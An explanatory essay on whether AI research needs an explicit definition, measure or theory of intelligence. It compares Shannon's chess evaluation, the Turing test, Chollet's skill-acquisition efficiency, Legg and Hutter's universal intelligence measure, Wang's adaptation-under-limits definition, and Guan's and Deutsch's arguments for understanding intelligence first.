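# Whether building AI requires an account of intelligence

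## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research that tries to build machines with the abilities people associate with intelligence. The field got its name in the 1950s, and its researchers have never agreed on what "intelligence" means. Some think AI cannot make steady progress until developers say what intelligence is and aim at it. Others think developers can leave the word undefined, work on making machines perform well, and find at some point that the machines have become intelligent.

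The rules of chess define checkmate, so observers can agree on who won. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, chose chess partly because its permitted moves and final aim are both sharply defined. Intelligence has no comparable definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began by admitting that "nobody really knows what intelligence is". In the same year, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, asked whether there was a solid definition that did not depend on comparison with humans, and answered "Not yet" (McCarthy, 2007, *What is Artificial Intelligence?*).

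Researchers have proposed many definitions of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) notes that Legg and Hutter condensed some seventy definitions into one sentence, and that two dozen prominent psychologists, asked in the 1980s to define intelligence, all gave somewhat different answers. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang sorts such definitions by their purpose. In Wang's terms, a dictionary definition reports how people already use a word, while a working definition sets a research goal and may depart from common usage.

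The dispute is about accounts of intelligence, meaning stated definitions, measures or theories of what intelligence is that someone uses to decide what to build or how to judge it. Wang argues that everyone who claims to do AI, including researchers who think the discussion is a waste of time, has a working definition, even if it is implicit and shows only in their choice of problems and tests. If implicit definitions counted as accounts, nobody could have worked on AI without one, and the answer would trivially be yes.

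### Minsky's definition and McCarthy's

The answer can depend on how AI is defined. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1968 that AI is the science of making machines do things that "would require intelligence if done by men". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* treats this as a standard formulation, alongside a similar one by McCarthy, another founder, about machines that behave in ways people would call intelligent in a human. Under Minsky's definition, a developer has many tasks to choose from and doesn't need to define intelligence. Playing chess takes intelligence in a person, so a chess program counts as AI however it works internally.

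McCarthy later defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He thought people, many animals and some machines had it in different kinds and degrees, and he rejected the yes-or-no question of whether a given machine is intelligent. He considered his definition incomplete because nobody could yet say in general which kinds of computation count as intelligent.

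It is also hard to say what has a "goal". In *Rich Sutton*, a page of notes on a 2016 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, Matuschak raises the question of whether a thermostat has one. Sutton's answer, which he took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a thing has a goal when an observer understands it better through its outcomes than through its mechanism. A householder who wants a warm room can treat the thermostat as trying to keep the temperature up, but a technician repairing it cannot. On this reading, inspecting the machine alone will not show whether it has goals.

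McCarthy's definition also doesn't specify how many goals a system must be able to achieve, so a chess program that achieves one very well might satisfy it. Legg and Hutter's summary of their seventy definitions adds the condition that a system achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". Much of the later argument is about that condition.

### Four kinds of explicit goal

People who say that an AI project needs an explicit goal may have any of four things in mind:

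- A task goal: a specified result in one task, such as winning at chess.
- A measure of general ability: a way of scoring how capable a system is across many tasks, preferably including some that its developers did not foresee. Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks, is meant to supply one.
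- A theory of how intelligence works: a claim about the mechanisms that produce intelligent behavior, which developers then try to build. A project that sets out to copy the structure of the human brain rests on a theory of this kind.
- A training objective: the quantity that a learning algorithm adjusts the system to increase or reduce.

A project can have one of these and lack the rest, as Shannon's chess program did. He described it in enough detail for somebody to code it, and its task goal could hardly have been clearer. The difficulty was that no computer could pursue checkmate directly. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, and Shannon put the number of possible continuations from the opening position at around 10^120. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. He therefore proposed a formula for scoring a position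 P without playing the game out. In compact notation it is a weighted sum of White's advantages over Black:

f(P) = Σ cᵢ(wᵢ − bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are how many of feature i White and Black have, and the coefficient cᵢ is the value of each one. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or a knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king counts 200, so that losing it outweighs everything else on the board. A pawn with one of three standard weaknesses subtracts half a point from its owner's score, each available legal move adds a tenth, and Shannon left room for further terms. If White has a queen where Black has a rook and everything else is level, White's score is 9 − 5 = +4. The program looks a few moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move that leads to the best score for White, assuming Black always replies to lower it.

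This program has no training objective, because it does not learn. Shannon wrote in the coefficients himself, described some of them as rough estimates, and provided nothing that would change them. It has no measure of general ability either, since the formula applies only to chess. Whether it contains a theory is less clear. Shannon borrowed from the maxims of good players and thought that they too calculate variations until the position settles down, which amounts to a small theory of chess skill. It is not a theory of intelligence, and he did not claim one. He expected that a successful chess machine would force people either to admit that thinking can be mechanical or to narrow what they mean by "thinking", and he was content for an account of intelligence to come after the machine.

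The formula also shows that programmers may give a machine only a stand-in for a task's goal, even when the goal is clear. Feng-hsiung Hsu helped build Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) wrote, "Chess computers optimize precisely what their programmers tell them to optimize." He added that this sometimes led to strange play not seen in humans, which his team had to correct by adding knowledge that no chess book contains.

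Once a program learns, the stand-in becomes a training objective. An early example is Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in 1959. *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation*, a paper on scoring chess positions, calls his work the precursor of modern machine learning in games. Samuel fixed the value of being ahead in pieces and let the program adjust the other weights in its formula, so that its score for each position moved closer to its score for the positions that came next. He wanted the program to win, but its training objective was to reduce the disagreement between successive scores.

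Most recent systems use neural networks to learn on a far larger scale. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, in an arrangement loosely inspired by the connections between brain cells. Training sets the weights. To produce a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, a developer supplies labeled photographs, and an algorithm measures how far the network's answers are from the labels and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Repeated many times, these adjustments turn random guesses into mostly correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a numerical reward instead of being given the correct answer, and changes to collect more reward. A game-playing system might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, in which case the training objective is nearly the same as the task goal.

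A network that has only memorized its training photographs will classify those perfectly but may fail on a new photograph of a cat. Generalization is success on cases that differ from those a system was built for or trained on. It ranges from small steps, such as recognizing a cat in a new photograph, to large ones, such as solving a new kind of problem. To check for it, researchers commonly use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and keep the test cases out of the training material. Chollet credits benchmarks with much of the progress in AI, because every team faces the same test and running it takes few resources. He also warns that teams that optimize for one score tend to lose whatever it leaves out. Most benchmarks set a task goal. A benchmark with sufficiently varied and unfamiliar problems could be said to measure general ability, though that claim would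 need defending.

### The emergence thesis

Developers who work only toward task goals and training objectives may still hope to produce intelligence. The emergence thesis is the claim that intelligence will arise as a by-product of pursuing performance. Guan argues against it in *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, an Oxford student thesis. Philosophers use "instrumental rationality" to mean acting in ways that serve one's ends, and Guan uses the term to stand for good performance. Guan distinguishes the emergence thesis from the stronger reduction thesis, the claim that intelligence simply is some precisely specified kind of instrumental rationality.

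The separation matters because McCarthy's definition comes close to reduction. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then a developer who improves that ability in a machine is already working on intelligence, and nothing is left to emerge. The emergence thesis has content only if intelligence includes something beyond the performance the developer pursued, such as success on new kinds of problems.

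*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) is a borderline case. It proposes that maximizing reward is enough to drive behavior that shows knowledge, learning, perception and the other abilities studied under the heading of intelligence. A developer who accepted this could specify a reward and wait for the abilities to develop because they help maximize it, which closely matches the emergence thesis. But the paper also proposes that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. That is a general statement about what intelligence is for, so it would be odd to count the paper as doing without an account of intelligence.

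The phrase "emergent abilities" has a separate meaning in research on language models, the neural networks that learn from large quantities of text to predict what comes next. There it means abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack, whether or not developers were aiming for them. For example, developers might train a series of models on arithmetic problems and find that only the largest gives correct answers. The ability would be emergent in this sense even though they had worked for it directly. The abilities that bear on the emergence thesis are those that no designer specified and that training did not directly reward. These are better called untargeted abilities, and they may improve gradually with model size rather than appear suddenly.

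### Necessity, speed and recognition

Defenders of an account of intelligence make three claims for it, often in the same paragraph. The first is that AI cannot progress toward intelligence without one. Guan says this outright. The second, weaker claim is that an account speeds progress by directing effort to the right problems. Chollet's remark that goal definitions and benchmarks are among the strongest drivers of science supports this claim, although he also writes, more strongly, that the field needs a definition to keep its promise. The third is that without an account nobody could recognize success. Wang comes close to this claim when he observes that people who mean different things by "AI" have little chance of agreeing on evaluation criteria or milestones.

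These claims need different evidence. A single clear case of intelligence that arose without an account would refute the claim that an account is necessary, but not the claim that one speeds up the work, since the same developers might have succeeded sooner with one. Testing the claim about speed requires comparing projects that had an account with similar projects that did not, and clean comparisons of this kind are rare. The claim about recognition concerns judging a machine rather than building it, since developers could in principle build an intelligent machine and then disagree about whether it was intelligent.

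Something similar happened with Deep Blue, on a smaller scale. The computer scientist Korf reports in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* that IBM's web pages denied that the machine used artificial intelligence. IBM seemed to equate AI with simulating human thought, and a machine that examined about 200 million positions a second was plainly doing something else. Korf replied that AI researchers had never confined themselves to human methods, and that Deep Blue's search technique was as good an example of AI as any. Neither side disputed how the machine worked or how well it played.

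The difficulty about recognition also affects the necessity claim. Anyone who offers a counterexample must persuade others that the system is intelligent, and a defender of the claim can always ask by what standard. This makes the claim hard to refute, but that doesn't quite count in its favor. Wang himself concedes that research can proceed without a clear definition, and that the boundaries of physics, chemistry and biology formed gradually.

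### Turing's test in place of a definition

A test can serve as a standard without a definition. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked "Can machines think?" but declined to define the terms. He reasoned that if ordinary usage fixed the meaning of "think", an opinion poll could answer the question, which he thought absurd. He dismissed the question as too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who puts typewritten questions to both and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes.

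Turing wanted to allow machines into the imitation game even if their builders, having used a largely experimental method, could not satisfactorily describe how they worked. Someone could therefore build a machine that passes without having a definition or theory of intelligence. Turing saw that the game might be unfair to a machine that thinks very differently from a person, but he answered that this need not worry anyone if a machine does play well. McCarthy later concluded likewise that a machine that passes should count as intelligent, while one that fails may only know too little about people to imitate them.

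Chollet thinks the Turing test has been a poor guide for research because it avoids defining or measuring intelligence and leaves that job to human judges, who have no clear definition or procedure of their own. He does not blame Turing, because he thinks Turing meant the game as part of a philosophical argument and later researchers mistook it for a goal. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent is asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds, and gives an answer that is wrong by a hundred. A developer trying to win the game would have reason to build in the delay and the error, though neither makes a machine more capable. Developers could track the proportion of interrogators who guess wrong each year, but that proportion depends on the interrogators as well as the machine. McCarthy noted that some people are easily led to believe that a rather dumb program is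 intelligent.

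## The case for defining and measuring intelligence first

Chollet's complaint about the Turing test is part of a larger argument he made in 2019. He argued that researchers end up with systems that do well on whatever they measure, and that for most of AI's history they have measured skill at particular tasks. He doesn't number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. AI has succeeded where researchers could state a goal precisely and measure progress toward it, and so far they have managed this only for narrow tasks.
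2. Any process that optimizes a stated goal takes shortcuts on whatever nobody is measuring.
3. Developers can raise a machine's skill at a known task as high as they like by building in knowledge or supplying data, so skill alone is no sign of general ability.
4. Researchers who want general ability must therefore say what it is, measure it and optimize for it.

### Why skill at a task is not enough

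The AI systems Chollet had in mind in 2019 were excellent at single tasks but poor at nearly all related ones. They needed a great deal of data, failed when a situation differed slightly from their training, and could not take on a new task until human researchers had reworked them. Chollet suggested that their successes were narrow perhaps because people had defined goals well enough to measure progress only in narrow settings. He was right to hedge, because other explanations also fit the pattern. Chess has an unusually clear goal, but it also has fixed rules, a small board and no hidden information, and any of these could explain why programmers made progress on it.

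His evidence about shortcuts is stronger. On Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions, teams compete for the best score on a fixed set of data, and the winning models are often too specialized to use on the real problem behind the competition. The teams had no reason to make their models efficient or easy to adapt, because the score did not reward it. Chollet thinks something similar happened with chess. People have to learn the game using abilities that are useful elsewhere, so observers reasonably take a person's skill at chess as a sign of intelligence. The inference fails for a machine like Deep Blue, whose builders could get the same result with methods that work only for chess.

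Chollet also says that developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or training data. A programmer can work out the best move in every tic-tac-toe position and store the answers in a table, and the program will never lose, though it has learned nothing. With enough stored examples to cover almost any situation, a program can find the nearest one and copy its answer, and it will look skilled until someone changes the task. One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from thousands of years' worth of simulated play.

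*What is Meant by AGI?* (2024) makes a related point about the AI effect, people's tendency to doubt that a problem ever took real intelligence once a machine has solved it. AI researchers can find this unfair. The paper explains that people look back and find that the human developers, rather than the machine, had solved the problem, and it concludes that intelligence is better defined as the capability to learn. The explanation fits Shannon's chess program well, since he wrote in the value of every piece himself. It fits less well when a program works out good moves that its developers did not know. To argue that such a program lacks intelligence, Chollet has to rely on how much practice it needed.

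### Chollet's definition as a formula

Chollet designed his definition, skill-acquisition efficiency, to charge a system for both kinds of purchase. It also gives more credit for skill on tests that lie far from the training. Much simplified, the formula is:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

- Skill is the level of performance that the system reaches on the task.
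- Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution that the training does not give away. It is 0 if the simplest program that fits the training cases also handles the test cases, and it approaches 1 as that program becomes less help.
- Priors are the part of the solution that the system already contained before training, whether its developers wrote it in or it came from somewhere else.
- Experience is the relevant information that the training offered the system and that it did not yet have. A system that needs the same lesson twice pays for it twice.

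In the full version, whoever applies the formula also sets a required skill level for each task, weights the tasks by importance, and averages over the courses of training the system might receive.

Suppose that two programs both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6. The first began with priors of 0.5 and needed experience of 0.7, so Chollet's formula gives it a score of 0.6 ÷ (0.5 + 0.7) = 0.5. The second began with priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. An ordinary test of skill would rate the two programs equally, but by Chollet's formula the second is four times as intelligent on this task. If the generalization difficulty were 0, both programs would score 0, however well they performed.

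Chollet offers this definition as a useful one for research, not as the "one true" definition of intelligence, and the result always depends on which tasks someone chooses to include. He argues that a fair comparison between a machine and a person has to start them with similar built-in knowledge, so he designed a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), around priors meant to be as close as possible to those people are born with. A benchmark of this kind can control for the quantities in the formula, but it does not calculate them. Chollet defines them by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would solve a task, and those lengths are hard to find.

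### Legg and Hutter's measure

An older proposal, Legg and Hutter's *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), also relies on the idea of a shortest program. Chollet asks how efficiently a system picks up skill, while Legg and Hutter ask how well it does across every kind of situation. They took several psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found three things in common: an agent, an environment, and a goal. The goal gave them the most trouble. Building it into the agent would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would exclude agents without language, such as dogs. Legg and Hutter therefore borrowed the reward from reinforcement learning and left the agent to find out what brings more of it. An environment can be as small as a game of tic-tac-toe or as large as a complex world.

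The agent and the environment take turns. The environment supplies an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the exchange continues. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards add up to 1 at most, which puts every environment on the same scale and avoids a separate rule for how much an early reward counts against a late one. They then define the intelligence of an agent π as

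Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

μ stands for an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer program could specify, including ones that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed reference computer. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

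Legg and Hutter favor simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. They illustrate this with an intelligence test question that asks what number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people say 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and its next number is 58. Both answers fit the sequence, but only 10 is marked correct, so the test already rewards a preference for simplicity.

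If there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits, their weights would be 2^(−3) = 0.125 and 2^(−10), or about 0.001. In this example, a specialist earns the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one, while a generalist earns half the reward in each.

| Agent | Reward in the 3-bit environment | Reward in the 10-bit environment | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
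| Specialist | 0 | 1 | about 0.001 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.063 |

By this measure, the generalist is more than 60 times as intelligent, but nearly all of its lead comes from the simple environment. Its total would still round to 0.063 if it earned nothing in the complex one. The measure rewards breadth mainly because there are many fairly simple environments, and an agent needs to do well in most of them to score highly.

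Deep Blue scores very low for the same reasons as the specialist, because specifying chess takes a fairly long program and chess is all Deep Blue can do. Legg and Hutter contrast it with an agent that any student could write, which keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. When it meets a familiar observation, it takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. In almost any environment with some regularity, it will earn more reward than an agent that always acts at random, and a version with a longer memory will earn more still. By this measure the simple agent presumably beats Deep Blue too, a result that some readers will find absurd and others exactly right.

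Legg and Hutter rank these agents by reasoning about them, because nobody can compute Υ. There are infinitely many environments, but K is the deeper problem. To show that the shortest program for an environment has 10 bits, someone would have to rule out every shorter program. Some programs never stop, and although a mathematician might work out by hand whether a few very short ones do, Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method works for every program. Finding a program that produces the environment therefore shows only that K is no larger than that program's length. Chollet's formula has the same difficulty because it uses the same kind of quantity. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure such as Levin's complexity, which counts a program's running time as well as its length, so that a search for the best program can abandon those that take too long.

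The choice of reference computer also affects the result, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. Suppose that on a different machine the specialist's environment took 2 bits and the other environment took 9. The specialist would now score 0.25 and the generalist about 0.126, reversing their order. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents that cope with many kinds of environment, but they accept that it could matter for agents simpler than the reference machine. Their reasoning gives the clearest rankings for these simpler agents. They say it is usually hard to establish in theory which of two more complex agents is more intelligent, and a developer choosing between two ambitious designs would face that problem.

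Chollet disputes the measure's aim as well as its practicality. He thinks any ability, including human intelligence, is general only relative to some range of problems. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, for example, but bad at finding the longest one. He sees no reason to expect a mind suited to every possible environment, and would rather measure machines over the range of tasks people can handle.

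### Wang's four tests for a definition

In August 2019, a few months before Chollet's paper, Wang published an argument for defining intelligence that does not depend on any particular measure of it. He claims that every AI researcher has a working definition, whether or not they admit it. This matters because, he argues, the definitions lead in different directions. He describes five kinds, based on what a researcher might try to reproduce: the structure of the brain, the outward behavior of a person, the ability to solve hard problems, particular mental functions such as planning or learning, or a general principle that governs how experience leads to action.

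Wang thinks these definitions of intelligence set different goals, though many researchers assume they are routes to the same goal or parts of one whole. A machine that imitates people has to make human mistakes, which a machine that solves hard problems should avoid, so progress by one definition can be a step backward by another. Even a perfect simulation of the brain might not reproduce human behavior, he points out, because behavior also depends on having a human body and past. A project may pursue several of these goals, but Wang thinks it needs to decide which one comes first. Otherwise its design decisions will follow different ideas of intelligence, and no technical fix will reconcile them. He says this problem is common but names no project that failed because of it.

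If everyone has to choose, they need some way to choose well. Wang adopts four criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1950 when he was looking for a good definition of probability:

- Similarity: the definition stays close to what people ordinarily mean. It has to include normal human beings, leave room for animals and machines, and exclude a program that merely sorts a list.
- Exactness: it draws a clear line, or at least gives a way to judge degrees. Defining intelligence by "thinking" or "mind" only moves the problem to another vague word.
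- Fruitfulness: it helps researchers decide what to build, including which features of human intelligence they can leave out.
- Simplicity: it picks out a few essential features from which many others follow.

Minsky's later description of intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems does well on similarity and simplicity but badly on exactness, because it doesn't specify which problems count. If all of them do, AI becomes another name for computer science, which two researchers cited by Wang were happy to accept. If only the problems that machines cannot yet solve count, then each problem they solve no longer belongs to the field. Wang admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's measure, but he doubts its similarity to ordinary usage and its fruitfulness. The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, a theoretical construction with unlimited computing power. Wang describes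 AIXI as in effect examining every possibility and picking the best, which people do not usually call an intelligent way to solve a problem.

Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited memory and speed, faces new tasks at any moment and under time pressure, and cannot refuse a task just because it wasn't prepared for that kind. Under this definition, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct or a conventional computer program. Wang has used the definition to design a reasoning system called NARS, which starts with almost no skills and is supposed to acquire them from experience. Because NARS rarely has the resources to finish a line of reasoning, it divides its time among many tasks according to their priority, and it may handle the same task differently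 the second time.

NARS shows that a definition can settle real design questions. It is weaker evidence that the definition leads toward intelligence. Wang did not design the system to compete with deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) or with programs made for specific tasks, so its successes and failures cannot be compared with theirs. The four criteria do not settle whether the definition leads toward intelligence either, since Wang admits that they conflict with one another and that each researcher decides how much weight to give each.

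### Late definitions and rival definitions

Sciences often define their concepts late, as Wang concedes. Defenders of early definitions can reply that AI differs from physics and biology. Physicists and biologists studied things that already existed, so they could point to examples while they argued about words. AI researchers, as Wang observes, usually use a definition to describe something they intend to build. The reply has some weight, but AI researchers can point to people as an example. They disagree about which features of people a machine needs to share, and they might work that out by building machines as well as by deciding in advance.

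A second difficulty is that the proposed definitions conflict. Wang cites a 2018 survey in which the researchers Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis identified hundreds of definitions of intelligence. His own article also met with disagreement. *Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"* (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) collects commentaries on it and his response.

The contributors to the special issue included Legg, Chollet and Tomáš Mikolov, a computer scientist known for his work on neural language models. Legg and Wang disagree about whether a definition of intelligence should include resource limits. In their 2007 paper, Legg and Hutter called adding such limits "either superfluous, or wrong", because people do not normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied. Suppose a machine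 had so much knowledge and computing power that it could solve every problem it met by a known procedure. Under Legg and Hutter's definition it could be the most intelligent thing in existence, while Wang would consider it a very good computer. Chollet's formula counts knowledge and experience against a system but leaves out computing power, although he acknowledges that it could be added.

Wang counts a system as adapting if it adjusts sensibly in light of past experience, even if the future differs from the past and the adjustment makes things worse. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accepted much of his definition but wanted task success to count for slightly more, as it does when people describe animals or human experts as intelligent. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objected that Wang had promised to define AI but had defined only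 intelligence, and that he had offered a theory of intelligence rather than a definition of the field.

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is the common name for machine ability as broad as a person's. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) writes that AI researchers disagree about what the term means and whether it means anything coherent at all. She adds that large companies and governments are making important decisions based on what they think AGI will involve.

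Wang is largely untroubled by the lack of agreement. He thinks that no working definition is the correct one, and that researchers with different definitions are working in different fields that share a name for historical reasons. His advice to individual projects still holds, since each can state its own aim and pursue it. But his view weakens the demand that developers "aim at intelligence", because the three accounts can imply contradictory choices. Suppose a team could double the amount of training data for its system. By Legg and Hutter's measure, it should do so if the system then succeeds in more environments. By Chollet's, the extra experience counts against the system unless it brings enough extra skill on unfamiliar problems. Wang would ask why the system stops learning when its training ends, since he defines intelligence as adaptation during the system's working life.

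### Necessary, or only useful

Wang claims that everyone has a definition of intelligence, but he counts implicit ones, so the claim cannot prove that AI needs an explicit account. He can still argue that a considered definition serves a project better than an unexamined one, though the history he tells gives this only modest support. Early projects such as the General Problem Solver, a 1950s program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer program aimed at machines broadly comparable to the human mind, and none of them reached its declared goal. Researchers then turned to practical problems and single mental functions, where they did better. Wang thinks they abandoned the field's original purpose, and he blames the founders' vague ideas of intelligence. He may be right, but he has no comparable case in which a clear definition led to success.

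Chollet's argument comes closer to proving necessity, but it depends heavily on the premise about shortcuts. The Kaggle example supports the claim that people who optimize one score often lose what the score omits. To prove necessity, Chollet would have to show that general ability is always among the things lost. A shortcut is attractive only while it takes less work than the alternative. A developer who wants a machine to play one game has little reason to make it general, but for ten thousand different tasks, one general method might be easier to build than ten thousand special ones. A developer who cared only about performance could then end up with general ability anyway. Chollet's reasoning does not rule this out, and only experience with such systems could show whether it happens.

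The premise about shortcuts also applies to his own remedy. Once developers optimize for a measure of general ability, it becomes another stated goal, and they can take shortcuts on whatever it omits. Wang sees this danger in intelligence tests made for people. People start with similar abilities, so someone who solves more of the problems has probably learned better, but a developer can build a machine that does well on the test and cannot do or learn anything else. He concludes that a fixed set of problems may not be able to measure machine intelligence at all. Chollet proposes testing systems on tasks that their developers have not seen either, so that nobody can prepare the solutions in advance. This makes shortcuts harder, though developers can still learn what sort of task to expect. Legg and Hutter's test includes every computable environment, so it omits nothing that a developer could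 exploit, but for the same reason nobody can run it.

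## The case for understanding how intelligence works before building it

A measure of intelligence can rank existing machines, but it isn't a method for building better ones. Legg and Hutter's formula gives a high score to any agent that earns reward in many environments, however it works internally. Some writers think developers need to know which mechanisms make up intelligence, and how these work together, before they can expect to build it.

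Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) was an early attempt at a theory of this kind. It describes general intelligence as a system of specialized, interdependent processes arranged in five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A developer who accepted the theory would know roughly which parts to build. More recently, Bui's *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) argues that AGI cannot emerge from the current kinds of neural network, however large.

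### Guan's relevance argument

Guan, whose Oxford student thesis rejects the emergence thesis, bases part of the case on the history of AI. Guan argues that AI advances when developers discover a new feature of intelligence and combine it with those they already have. Guan calls this the featuring view and rejects the enhancement view, which the milestones alone might suggest, that AI improves because developers keep giving the same sort of machine more computing power, memory and training. In the second half of the twentieth century, researchers concentrated on knowledge, logical inference and search. In this century they worked out how to make machines recognize patterns by learning from data. AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go in 2017, searched through possible moves as Deep Blue had, but its developers added neural networks, which came from a separate line of research.

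Developers then have to decide which features are relevant. Guan considers a feature relevant if it is a crucial aspect of intelligence. Researchers took up logic and search because people reason and look ahead, and pattern recognition because people recognize objects and spoken words. A developer who holds the emergence thesis cannot choose features this way, because doing so requires a claim about what intelligence is.

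That developer could simply add a feature and see whether the machine performs better. Guan has two replies. First, some features improve performance only once the rest of the system is ready for them. Researchers sidelined neural networks at first because they lacked the data and computing power to see much benefit, so a performance test in 1960 would have been misleading. Second, quick gains can fail to lead to further progress. Guan thinks this happened during the "AI winters", periods when enthusiasm and funding for the field fell. Researchers kept making small improvements, which may have drawn attention away from the techniques that later revived the field.

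The first reply is right about performance tests in 1960, but an account of intelligence might have done no better. Researchers of that period who asked what human intelligence consists of often answered logic, knowledge and search, and Guan's own explanation is that they worked on these features for that reason. They chose features by their relation to intelligence, as Guan recommends, and the choice led them away from neural networks. A researcher who thought that intelligence depends on the structure of the brain would have chosen differently, but nobody could show at the time which account was correct. Researchers eventually returned to neural networks because of their performance, once there was enough data and computing power to get good results from them.

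A developer who cares only about performance can also allow for methods that succeed late by checking how much they improve with more computing power. Suppose that method A scores 60, 62 and 63 percent with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power, while method B scores 20, 35 and 50. A is ahead at every level, but B gains 15 points with each tenfold increase and should overtake A at the next one. A developer who expects larger computers therefore has a good reason to keep working on B, without needing an account of intelligence. This check would not help a method that does so badly on small machines that no trend is visible, and neural networks may have been in that position in 1960.

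The second reply is harder to assess because Guan doesn't name a technique that researchers passed over for a quick gain. This could well have happened, but an account of intelligence can cause the same waste. Researchers convinced that logic is essential have a reason to keep refining logical programs long after the gains have stopped.

Guan also claims that a machine will lack any feature its developers did not add, however well it performs. He imagines a version of Deep Blue rebuilt for Go, with much more computing power and expert knowledge. Even if it won, he says, it would not have begun to recognize patterns on the board. This is convincing for a handwritten program, because extra computing power only lets it search further, but less so for AlphaGo. Its developers supplied neural networks and a way to train them, but did not write out the patterns that the networks learned to recognize.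 Developers can add pattern recognition by writing it themselves or by supplying a method that finds it, and they need to know much less about patterns to supply the method.

### Deutsch on programming creativity

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, identifies human-level intelligence with creativity, by which he means guessing new explanations and criticizing them. He considers this the ability that matters most, and argues that programmers cannot produce it the way they produce other abilities, because they cannot specify in advance what a creative program should output.

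Deutsch makes the argument most clearly in an earlier essay for the magazine *Aeon*. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, quotes the main steps. For a program that converts temperatures, a programmer can list the correct outputs and check the program against them. But if a program is meant to come up with a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material physicists infer from its gravity, the programmer can't list the acceptable answers in advance, because any explanation the programmer has already thought of would not be new. Deutsch concludes that the program would need an algorithm that creates explanations, and that nobody can write one without first understanding how people create them.

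Deutsch doesn't expect better versions of existing programs to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Programmers improved chess programs by confining them ever more narrowly to moves likely to lead to a fixed goal. A person can decide in the middle of a game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a new game. Deutsch says that chess programs can play chess because programmers have designed such ideas out of them. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a talk listed by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he likewise said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

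Deutsch objects to using evolutionary algorithms to build AI without first understanding intelligence. In the best-known kind, according to the magazine *Discover*, a program creates a random population of possible solutions, tests each one, copies the most successful with small changes, and repeats until a solution works. The programmer doesn't need to know the solution but does need a test. Deutsch argues that if the test is Turing's, the judges must already be able to think, so nobody could automate it without first building an AGI. People could act as the judges instead, but he sees no reason to assume that a program that keeps a judge unsure for longer is closer to thinking. He also objects on moral grounds, because evolving thinking beings in a virtual world would cause vast suffering, and says a successful experiment would be the most immoral in history.

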